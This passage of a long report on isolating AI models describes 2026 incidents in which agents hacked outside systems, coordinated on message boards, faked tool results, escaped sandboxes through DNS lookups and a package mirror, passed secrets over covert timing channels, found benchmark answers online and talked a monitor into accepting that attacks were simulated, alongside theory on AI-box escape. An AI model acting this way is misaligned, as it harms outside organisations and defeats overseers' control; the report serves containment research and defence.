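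Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would help the others learn about the scorer. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents recognised the activity as hacking and refused to join. In this case, messages changed what some agents were willing to do, so separating instances from one another does more than stop them from sharing information.

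Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the faked tool results. A developer that isolates a suspect model would be safer relying on traffic records from separate equipment that the model can't reach.

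OpenAI asked for an outside investigation of 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues put the formal start of the scope at 26 June, but nearly all their data comes from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although instances of that model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Their counts are more trustworthy than their account of motive. They could check the counts by tracing a sample of messages back to individual agents, but their evidence on motive is mostly passages that Sol selected.

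### Anthropic's connected test environments

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July, reported three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. All the runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected, so the models could get online without breaking through any barrier.

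Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The incident dated from January, and the first search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this search found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
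|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (one run) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
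| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other incidents for about three. Anthropic had reached two of the three attacked organisations in the July report by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity.

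In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying that Claude had believed the prompt and so treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

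The new explanation is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the same tool results without the rest of the transcript, and these instances were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

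In similar reruns, the internal research model usually continued the attack, which made it look less careful than it had in July. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the test really was a simulation. The evidence for biased reasoning is still considerably stronger than the evidence for the July explanation, which largely took the models' own statements at face value.

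The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* identifies the supply chain for evaluations as the main problem, since one outside partner had built all the environments. That explains the open connection, but not why Opus 4.7 went on attacking a company it had recognised as real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow a connection only to the service that runs the model and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to break out under close supervision before a test. In prompts, testers should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none, because a false claim of that kind had given Claude a ready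 reason to dismiss what it saw.

Anthropic also added a real-time monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company later tested several monitors on the old transcripts. A new one that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A log of network connections avoids this weakness because it records where the traffic went, regardless of what the model believed.

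### A gap in name lookups

OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, a research model in training got past the restrictions while working on an information-search task. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the model was not supposed to have internet access but could still look up website addresses on a name server. It sent queries to a public chatbot through that server. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in the filtering of these lookups.

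OpenAI's monitoring caught this breach much faster than the July break-in. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), it flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, which limited the value of fast detection. The model kept running for another two and a half hours, much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's new rule gave responders to rule out a false alarm.

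The connection could carry little data. A website name can hold only about 250 characters, so sending out a one-terabyte model would take around four billion lookups, while a question to a chatbot fits into very few. The gap was therefore nearly useless for self-exfiltration but sufficient for outside coordination, and the model used it to exchange messages with another AI system without permission. In the published accounts, it was looking for help with its task.

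OpenAI admitted to a "gap in our controls over network restrictions". CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that OpenAI paused work in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system to look for other weaknesses. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it would train frontier models without internet access.

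Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence of another possible incident in September, an attempt by an OpenAI agent to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. By then the company had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before its July clean-up, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

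### Permitted services and impossible tasks

Both of OpenAI's failures involved a service that the sandbox was allowed to contact, one for installing packages and the other for looking up names. Both services could pass requests to outside machines, though neither looks like internet access in a list of settings. A developer checking whether a suspect model is offline has to find out what the machine at the other end of each permitted connection can reach. Anthropic's failure was simpler, and a basic connection test before the first run would probably have revealed it.

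At both companies, models often began looking for workarounds when they couldn't do what the developer had asked. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

These figures show that agents with hopeless tasks looked for ways around them, but they don't isolate the effect of cutting the network. Many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible for reasons unrelated to the network. Wijk and colleagues cite the test's creators, who estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Harder tasks also keep agents working longer, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of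 reasoning an agent did.

The May tasks are more direct evidence about network cuts, because the agents were missing files they couldn't reach from inside the sandbox. Those are only two cases, but in its wider review of training, OpenAI similarly found that models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

Anthropic's incidents fit this pattern. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one, and the internal research model started scanning the internet when it could not reach its target. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.

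A developer that cuts off a suspect model should therefore also change the tasks it gives the model. If some tasks still need a connection, each attempt gives the model a reason to test the barrier. The model also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI has begun rewarding models in training for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Test scores, weights and production safeguards

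The models in all these cases appear to have been trying to score well on tests or finish tasks their developers had given them. Neither company has reported that a model copied its weights out. OpenAI's timeline, which runs to 20 July, includes no such copying, although by the end of it the agents had administrator rights over a research cluster. Anthropic said that in its first three incidents Claude neither exfiltrated itself nor deliberately tried to escape.

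The cases are therefore strong evidence that these barriers had gaps, but they don't establish much about what a model would do if it wanted to leave. Such a model might be harder to catch. OpenAI's responders discovered the agents' administrator account in July only because heavy traffic had crashed the mirror, and a model trying to stay hidden would have good reason to avoid causing such a crash.

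OpenAI replies that its tests ran without the safeguards in its products. In its preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and harness from its public products could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tried its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, on transcripts from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. These results are fairly good evidence that the July behaviour would be much rarer in OpenAI's products.

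It is less reassuring about a suspect model, because instructions work only if the model follows them, and its developer has reason to doubt that it will. Even a hundredfold reduction, applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, would have left seven, and the message board the attackers used had started with a single agent's request for help.

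## Whether a box can hold a more capable AI

The models that reached the internet in 2026 did so through specific flaws, which OpenAI and Anthropic could fix once they knew about them. Some writers on AI safety have long argued against relying on isolation, which they call "boxing", because they think no series of fixes would be enough to contain a much more capable system.

1. A boxed system is useful only if information comes out.
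2. A sufficiently capable system can turn any outgoing channel, human or technical, to its own ends.
3. Nobody can tell in advance when a system has become that capable.
4. A developer therefore can't rely on a box.

### Where the argument came from

The technical part of the problem is older than the worry about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program somebody else wrote and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A dishonest program could write the data to storage that its owner reads later. It could hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It could also use a covert channel, which is one not built to carry messages, such as the load the program puts on the machine.

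Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He rejected it as impractical because an ordinary program needs the operating system to open a file or share the processor, and both can leak information. He proposed instead to list every channel and let the customer decide what goes into each one, for example by agreeing on the bill in advance. He conceded that no rigorous method was likely to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

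Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, shifted attention to the people outside the box. In his 2002 dialogue, one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communication line to the programmers. The other answers that an AI far more intelligent than humans would persuade the programmers to let it out, because "humans are not secure".

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which the AI lives in a simulated world and no information gets out. He thought this pointless, since people have to observe a system to benefit from it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

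Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists the others as rewards that humans control, inferior hardware or data, and tripwires that shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that a developer has to test a system to learn what it can do, but the test itself may be unsafe if the system is capable enough.

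### What is left of a model that can say only yes or no

Few people dispute that a box with no output is useless. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of an AI kept in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, where it would be of no benefit to its owners. But the premise leaves open how much information has to come out. Yampolskiy suggested in 2012 that the AI answer only yes-or-no questions.

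Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and twenty can distinguish about a million. That is enough to pick the best of several existing designs, or to identify the one file in a thousand that contains a fault. The arrangement works best where somebody can easily check the answer, as an engineer can by opening the file identified as faulty.

Harder work suffers much more, and Rinberg and colleagues' test of the ten-question method gives a rough idea of how much. On 34 competition mathematics problems that a small model had failed and a stronger one could solve, the small model solved about 7% with the strong model's answers and about 11% when it answered its own questions. The sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful, but the results show no sign that the strong model's ten bits helped.

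Better questions would get more out of the strong model. On a set of short Python programming tasks, the recovery rate rose from 38% to 52% when the strong model both wrote and answered the questions. But a developer couldn't do this with a suspect model, because the questions are free text and would have to leave the box.

A yes-or-no answer can also carry more than one bit if the model controls when the answer arrives. Lampson's remedy for this kind of leak was to make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern the customer sets, even if that slows the program down. A developer could do the same by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

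Limiting a model to one-word answers doesn't make those answers true. If staff ask whether a piece of software is safe to release and act on the reply, a single false "yes" can lead them to release something harmful. They can check the model's honesty by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, but a capable model may recognise some of these and answer them honestly while lying on others.

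The premise is correct, but it restricts the developer less than it first appears to. A model limited to a few bits of output can check other people's work and choose among their options, but it can't write a program or explain its reasoning. That reasoning is much of what a developer would want to see from a model it suspects.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky tested the claim about persuasion by playing the AI himself. In March 2002, he and a volunteer, Nathan Russell, typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Russell played the gatekeeper and would receive $10 if he kept the AI in the box, but he let it out. That July, David McFadzean was offered $20 in the same role and also let it out.

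Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

These five gatekeepers weren't a random sample of people, since all of them had sought out or agreed to the challenge. Even with a random sample, a result of three in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players also promised never to reveal what they had said, so nobody else can judge which arguments worked or whether they would work on trained staff. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy so that sceptics couldn't read the winning argument and insist that they would have resisted it. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

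The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game make it even harder to apply the results to a real company. Some favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, has sole power to release the AI and can't consult a friend or a committee. The person playing the AI also decides the result of any test, so he can offer a cure for cancer and declare that it works.

Other rules favour the gatekeeper, who may refuse for any reason or none. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let it go. Tricks don't count, such as getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint or grant a little internet access. The player acting as the AI is also human and has only a couple of hours, while the staff guarding a real model would have to keep refusing for months.

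The games show that someone who has firmly resolved to refuse can still be persuaded. They are weak evidence about a company in which no single person can open the box, as under the two-person rule in the SL5 draft. If a model had an independent 60% chance of persuading each guard, it would have a 36% chance of persuading both. The real chance could be higher, because a model that talks to both guards could use one to influence the other.

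Some guards are now models too. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems Mythos 5 was attacking were simulated. Mythos 5 wasn't trying to persuade the monitor, but this is better evidence than the games are that reading a model's arguments can mislead a guard, because Anthropic could examine the whole transcript.

### A limit that doesn't depend on who is sending

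A channel's capacity limits an AI more reliably than a guard's resolve does. A link that carries n bits can convey at most 2ⁿ different messages, however intelligent the sender is. A model's weights contain far more information than a slow link can carry in a year, so even a highly capable model could not send its weights over one within that time. The premise that a capable system can use any channel for its own ends is therefore false when it needs to move a large amount of data.

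The claim that a box can't hold a more capable AI is much harder to refute when the AI only needs to send out a small amount of data. At 40 words a minute, everything a person could type in a two-hour AI-box game comes to roughly 30 kilobytes, which even a very low cap on outgoing data would let through. The length of a message is also a poor guide to its effect, which depends on what the reader already knows and is ready to do. For example, a single bit could tell someone outside to start a plan they have already prepared.

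Capacity limits also apply only to the channels a developer has found. Lampson noted that a program can communicate through any effect it has on a machine's performance, however faint, because a suitable code can overcome the noise, though the data rate may be very low. He suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might do better to limit the capacity of covert channels than to pay to close them all.

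A developer likewise can't expect to eliminate short messages, so it has to decide how many bits to allow and who may read them.

### Why no program can vet every other program

A developer that could reliably tell whether a system was dangerous would know when to stop trusting the box. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such a reliable test is impossible in principle for a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

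1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program whose stopping is in question. Write a second program that runs the first one to the end and then does something harmful.
3. The second program does harm only if the first one stops, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful step.
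4. Ask the checker whether the second program is harmful. Its answer also settles whether the first program stops.
5. The checker would therefore solve Turing's problem for every program. Nothing can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and take the state of the whole world as input. Checking such a system would mean checking arbitrary programs, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable". They add that approximate methods remain possible, with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

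The proof is sound, and its first part applies a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. How the proof applies to any real system is less clear. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, objects that engineers need to check only a particular program, not every possible one. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have likewise proved that one specific operating system works as its designers intended.

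CSER also suggests designing an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. That suggestion is less practical now that coding agents routinely write and run new programs. CSER's point about particular programs is more useful when a developer applies it to the barrier. A model with a trillion parameters may be impossible to analyse, but a device that counts outgoing bytes can be simple enough for engineers to check completely. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal proofs of correctness because they work only for highly restricted programs, but a developer should want the barrier to use that kind of program.

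The proof also depends on a definition of containment that differs from an air gap: a control must stop the AI whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. No control can sort every case correctly, but a barrier that blocks everything doesn't have to sort cases, and neither does a link too slow to send the weights out. The proof itself assumes, in step 3, that the first program does no harm while it runs because it is isolated from the outside world.

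Neither a person nor a monitoring model can guarantee a correct verdict on every program a suspect model might write. A developer that lets such programs out of the box accepts some risk each time it lets one out, even if its reviewers are very good.

### Attacking the box with the best available models

A developer that can't prove its box is secure can still test it by attacking it with its strongest models. OpenAI did this after the September breach, as it announced in its October 2026 post *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), teams of agents tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate between environments meant to be isolated.

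They used hundreds of billions of tokens. Even one hundred billion tokens of English would fill about 750,000 novels. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the agents included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber.

OpenAI told the agents to look for weaknesses and gave some of them source code and technical documentation, advantages that a suspect model might not have. Their successes don't show that a model would have escaped as quickly without this help. But such help makes a test of the box more demanding, and a developer should want its tests to be harder on the box than a real escape attempt would be.

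The agents found weaknesses of all three kinds OpenAI had asked about. Some combined several software flaws to get out of lightweight virtual machines, which give each task its own simulated computer, and ran code on the real machine underneath. Others found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that offered limited internet connectivity. Agents also passed made-up secrets between isolated machines through covert channels, in Lampson's sense. They did this by exploiting the timing of shared hardware, without a network link or a file that both machines could write to. OpenAI said most of the hidden channels were slow and would be difficult to use.

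OpenAI patched its software, tightened its network restrictions and added monitoring, including systems to detect covert communication. It also contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to the open-source projects gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, which other companies use to isolate programs. Kitson reports that OpenAI still can't isolate its environment completely, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. OpenAI said its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, but it acknowledged that stronger models might find weaknesses it doesn't know about. Its claim can cover only the attempts it has some way of discovering.

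A separate result from December gives an idea of how fast the attackers are improving. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak path for models to find. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

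| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended (reported in April 2026) | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The network also had many connected machines to move between, as a working company's network does. An air gap with a guarded door offers far fewer openings, and Zero Energy didn't test one.

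The result supports the premise that nobody can tell in advance when a system has become capable enough. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. Anyone who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had good reason to call it secure.

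Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a different outcome from another test, in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top tier, "Elite". A box could still hold today's models if breaking it is as hard as an Elite challenge, but a developer can't assume that its own box is that hard to break.

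Testing is at least cheap for a large AI company. If all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had failed, its true chance of success could still have been as high as 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, which would cost around $50,000 at $168 a run. But this calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the model is really trying. A suspect model asked to test its own box might report the minor flaws and hide the most serious one. A developer would need testers that it trusts more, and these may be less capable than the suspect.

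OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and hopes that its safeguards will grow stronger along with the models. Defenders have some advantages, since they can read their own source code and fix a flaw before a suspect model exploits it. Human effort still matters. When the AI Security Institute used frontier models to look for wrong settings in its own research systems, the methods that staff put more work into gave more conclusive results.

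Defenders can't test a box with a model that doesn't exist yet. A new, more capable model is therefore first held in a box that has been tested only with weaker ones, a problem that Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy described in 2016. Frequent testing during training helps by making each step in capability between tests smaller, but some uncertainty remains at every step.

### Time and evidence

Many defenders of boxing claim that a box delays an escape and makes the attempt visible, not that it can hold any system indefinitely. Lampson made a similar observation about dishonest programs, which "may well be trapped as a result of an attempt to escape". Bostrom's tripwires can also detect escape attempts when a developer sets them at the boundary of the box.

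This weaker claim is compatible with the premise that nobody can tell in advance when a system has become capable enough to get out. The developer only has to notice an escape attempt while it is under way and stop the model before it succeeds. The other two premises still apply, since the model's output has to leave the box and the model may misuse that output.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on the people watching as well as the barrier. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a good chance to intervene. Its fastest run would have left much less time. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests, slightly longer than Astra's entire fastest run. In September the alarm came within 15 minutes, but the run didn't end until about two and a half hours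 after the model's first unauthorised connection.

The developer can also learn about the model from an attempt to get out. Most of the models that broke through barriers in 2026 seem to have been trying to finish a task or raise a score, so an attempt doesn't prove hostile aims. The developer can examine what the model did once it was out and whether it tried to hide its actions. The developer can also repeat the situation with a task that the model can complete inside the box. If the model still tries to leave, the innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

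The absence of escape attempts is harder to interpret. A model that does not want to leave will make none, but neither will one that expects to be caught and is waiting for a better opportunity. Boxing therefore gives the most warning about impatient or careless models. If a patient model could get past the alarms on its first attempt, the developer's only protection would be the delay from physical limits, such as the speed of the outgoing link.

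## Which tasks are lost without a live network

Cutting a model's network connection removes only the tasks that depend on something outside the model, since most of its skill is in its weights. Even much of the work that models now do over the internet doesn't need a live connection, because a saved copy of a page would often be enough. Which tasks a developer loses depends on how old the information can be and whether the model has to act on the outside world or only read about it.

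### Four kinds of task

| What the task needs | Examples | Controls that still permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from outside | Proving a theorem, editing a supplied contract, fixing a fault in an existing program | All of them, including a full air gap |
| Material that changes slowly | Reading a library's documentation, installing a known version of a package, reviewing older research | An offline web copy or an allowlist; an air gap if staff bring the material in |
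| Live information | Checking today's prices, a new security flaw or who holds an office now | An allowlist that includes the right site |
| Action outside | Sending an email, booking a flight, running a customer's server, defending a network under attack | An allowlist that lets the model send data to the service |

An egress cap alone would hinder almost none of these tasks, though it would matter for a model that publishes video or backs up large systems. An allowlist can permit any of the tasks, but each destination must be approved separately, so it suits a model that checks one supplier's prices much better than one that compares hundreds of shops.

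Whether a question needs a live connection can depend on how the answer will be used. A model can use its weights, a page saved last month or the company's website this morning to identify who runs a large company. The answer from the weights is usually good enough for a history essay, but a lawyer addressing a formal notice needs the one from the website.

Old information can do real harm when new security flaws appear. In October 2026, two serious flaws became public in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the Dutch national cyber security centre took its own website offline as a precaution. A model with a web copy from September could have checked a company's servers for every flaw it knew of and declared them safe.

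When a task ends in an action, the model can often do most of the work and leave the last step to a person. For example, it can draft an email for a member of staff to read and send. This takes little staff time for ten emails a day but a great deal for ten thousand. Defending a live network is too urgent to wait for a person to carry out each step. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of passwords and keys before staff began to stop them. An isolated model could have studied the logs afterwards, but it couldn't have blocked anything in time.

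### How much work depends on a connection

OpenAI's training programme suggests that saved material can replace a live connection for a lot of work. According to Huxiu, all reinforcement learning (training through practice tasks) for OpenAI's frontier models now takes place offline. The tasks still include searching, browsing and operating a computer. OpenAI would probably not accept offline training for long if it made the models much worse at using the web. But OpenAI can drop any training task that the saved material doesn't support, while a customer can't drop an urgent question for that reason.

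Businesses may depend more on connections, since most tool use on Anthropic's platform involves tools that customers run themselves. Some of these tools place orders or change records, and others only look something up in a database in the customer's own building, so that share doesn't measure how much of the work needs the internet. But all of the work needs a link between the customer and Anthropic, so a full air gap at Anthropic would stop it.

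The gap between a model's benchmark scores with and without search depends largely on the choice of benchmark. BrowseComp, for example, tests skill at browsing the web, so a model without search should lose far more there than it would in everyday writing and coding.

A score with search can also be too high. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them, which Anthropic disclosed in March 2026. Part of the apparent benefit of a live connection in such a test is access to the answers. A developer with a suspect model would learn more by also testing it with search over a saved copy of the web, the most likely replacement for live access.

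A survey that sorts requests by subject would miss some tasks that need the internet, because a long task may need it at only one point. Suppose that 5% of an agent's steps need a live page and that each task has 20 steps. If the steps are independent, about 64% of the tasks will need a live page at least once. A count of web searches, by contrast, would overstate the need for the internet, because a model with a search tool may look up facts it already knows.

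An average over all customers would be a poor guide to how much work a suspect model would lose without a live network, because a developer that has withdrawn the model from the public will mostly want it for code, mathematics, data analysis and research on the model itself. Much of that work needs only supplied files or saved material. A company that uses its models mainly to answer customers or run their systems would lose nearly all of that work.

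### Building a copy of the web

According to Huxiu, OpenAI saved and indexed a large number of real web pages so that a model can search and browse them much as it would the internet. Each task's permissions determine which tools, files and services the model can use. Agents meant to work together can share certain resources, and the rest stay separate.

The copy has to return nothing when a page is missing. A cache that fetches missing pages from the live web is still connected to the internet, as OpenAI's package mirror was in July. The copy should also be read-only, or agents could leave notes for one another in it.

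Saved pages don't respond to what a model does, so a model needs a working site to practise shopping or managing a project. WebArena, an independent research project that Huxiu cites as a forerunner, supplies a shop, a forum, a content management system and a site for software projects, which researchers can run on their own machines. It also includes a map and an encyclopedia. WebArena scores tasks by their outcome, so if the task is to create a project folder, it checks whether the right folder now exists on the site.

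AI companies also pay others to rebuild real sites. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counts more than 35 companies that sell practice environments for training. Some hire overseas developers to reproduce the look of sites such as the food delivery service DoorDash. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Two hundred copies would cost $4 million, which a large developer can easily afford, but they would cover only a tiny part of the web.

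A cheaper and broader approach is to have another AI model generate the site's responses. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues for placing a simulation trained on records of real interactions between agents and tasks that are complex, expensive or high-stakes. Agents can then practise in the simulation at low cost.

The Decoder, an AI news site, mentions a study by Microsoft Research and US universities in which trained language models predicted the state of an environment with over 99% accuracy. If each step were exactly 99% accurate and errors were independent, a 100-step session would have only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. The Decoder also describes a related design in which the simulation is itself a website, but notes that the demonstrations were fairly simple and that nobody had shown it working with many agents at once.

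| Kind of copy | What a model can do in it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Saved pages | Search and read real text | Nothing happens when the model submits a form |
| Rebuilt sites | Fill in forms, place mock orders, create projects | Somebody has to build each site, and its data may be invented |
| Generated pages | Visit almost any page and get a plausible response | The facts on the page may be false |

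For a suspect model that is doing useful work, saved pages are usually the best substitute for a live network. A generated page can teach a model how to book a flight, but a researcher can't rely on one to find out what a paper found.

### What goes stale and what breaks

OpenAI sells a similar service to organisations with strict rules on data, including some in health care and government. In this service, ChatGPT searches only pages that OpenAI has stored and indexed. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* recommends this kind of search for research on stable subjects, but advises against relying on it for the latest information, for work that depends on one particular page, or as proof of what a page said at a given time.

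Saved pages vary in age. OpenAI updates some content quickly but does not guarantee when it will update any given page, and a result may not include the date OpenAI saved it. A model can therefore combine a page from last week with one from last year without any sign that they disagree because one is older. A developer that builds its own copy can avoid much of this problem by recording when it saved each page and showing that date to the model.

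Some pages never enter the collection. Site owners can tell crawlers to stay away or block them, and crawlers often miss pages that are new, rarely visited or deep inside a large site. Pages behind a login are usually absent too. Pages that run scripts or change for each visitor may be saved incomplete, so a price comparison might be missing its prices. OpenAI suggests that users upload or paste in missing content, which also works for an isolated model if someone is available to do it.

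A saved copy of the web is more likely to lack obscure pages than popular ones. The manual for a popular programming library is easy to save, but a discussion of an obscure fault in that library may exist on a single page that no crawler has visited. Losing network access therefore hinders specialised research more than general reading.

The model that escaped in September was doing specialised research of this kind. Huxiu reports that OpenAI had given it details of a person's life and clues about a blog, and asked it to identify the person. It found no match with its search tool, tried other search engines without success, and then looked for other connections, as models had done before when their tasks were blocked. It reached an outside chatbot and passed on the clues but never identified the person, so a live connection would not necessarily have allowed it to complete the task.

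### Learning on copies, working on live sites

Training on the live web is expensive, and the results are hard to compare because pages may change between attempts. A fixed collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia, is fast and gives every attempt the same conditions, but it covers a narrow range of material. Neither fact shows whether skills learned on copies carry over to real sites.

Experiments with small models suggest that practice on copies of websites can improve a model's performance on live sites, if the copies are detailed enough. In one case, practice on shallow copies lowered a model's success rate on live sites in the same subject areas from 80% to 75%. Practice on copies with more working parts raised it from 80% to 85% in one area and from 48% to 65% in another.

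That is encouraging for a company that wants to train a model offline and release it to work online, as OpenAI does. It is less relevant to a suspect model that will stay offline, because its usefulness depends on how well it works from the copy itself. For example, a model that has practised on a detailed offline shop still can't look up today's prices.

### The coding agent with less and less access

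The engineer's coding agent has to move an old program to a newer version of a library. The table compares what the agent can do under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Installing the library | Reading the documentation | Reporting to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
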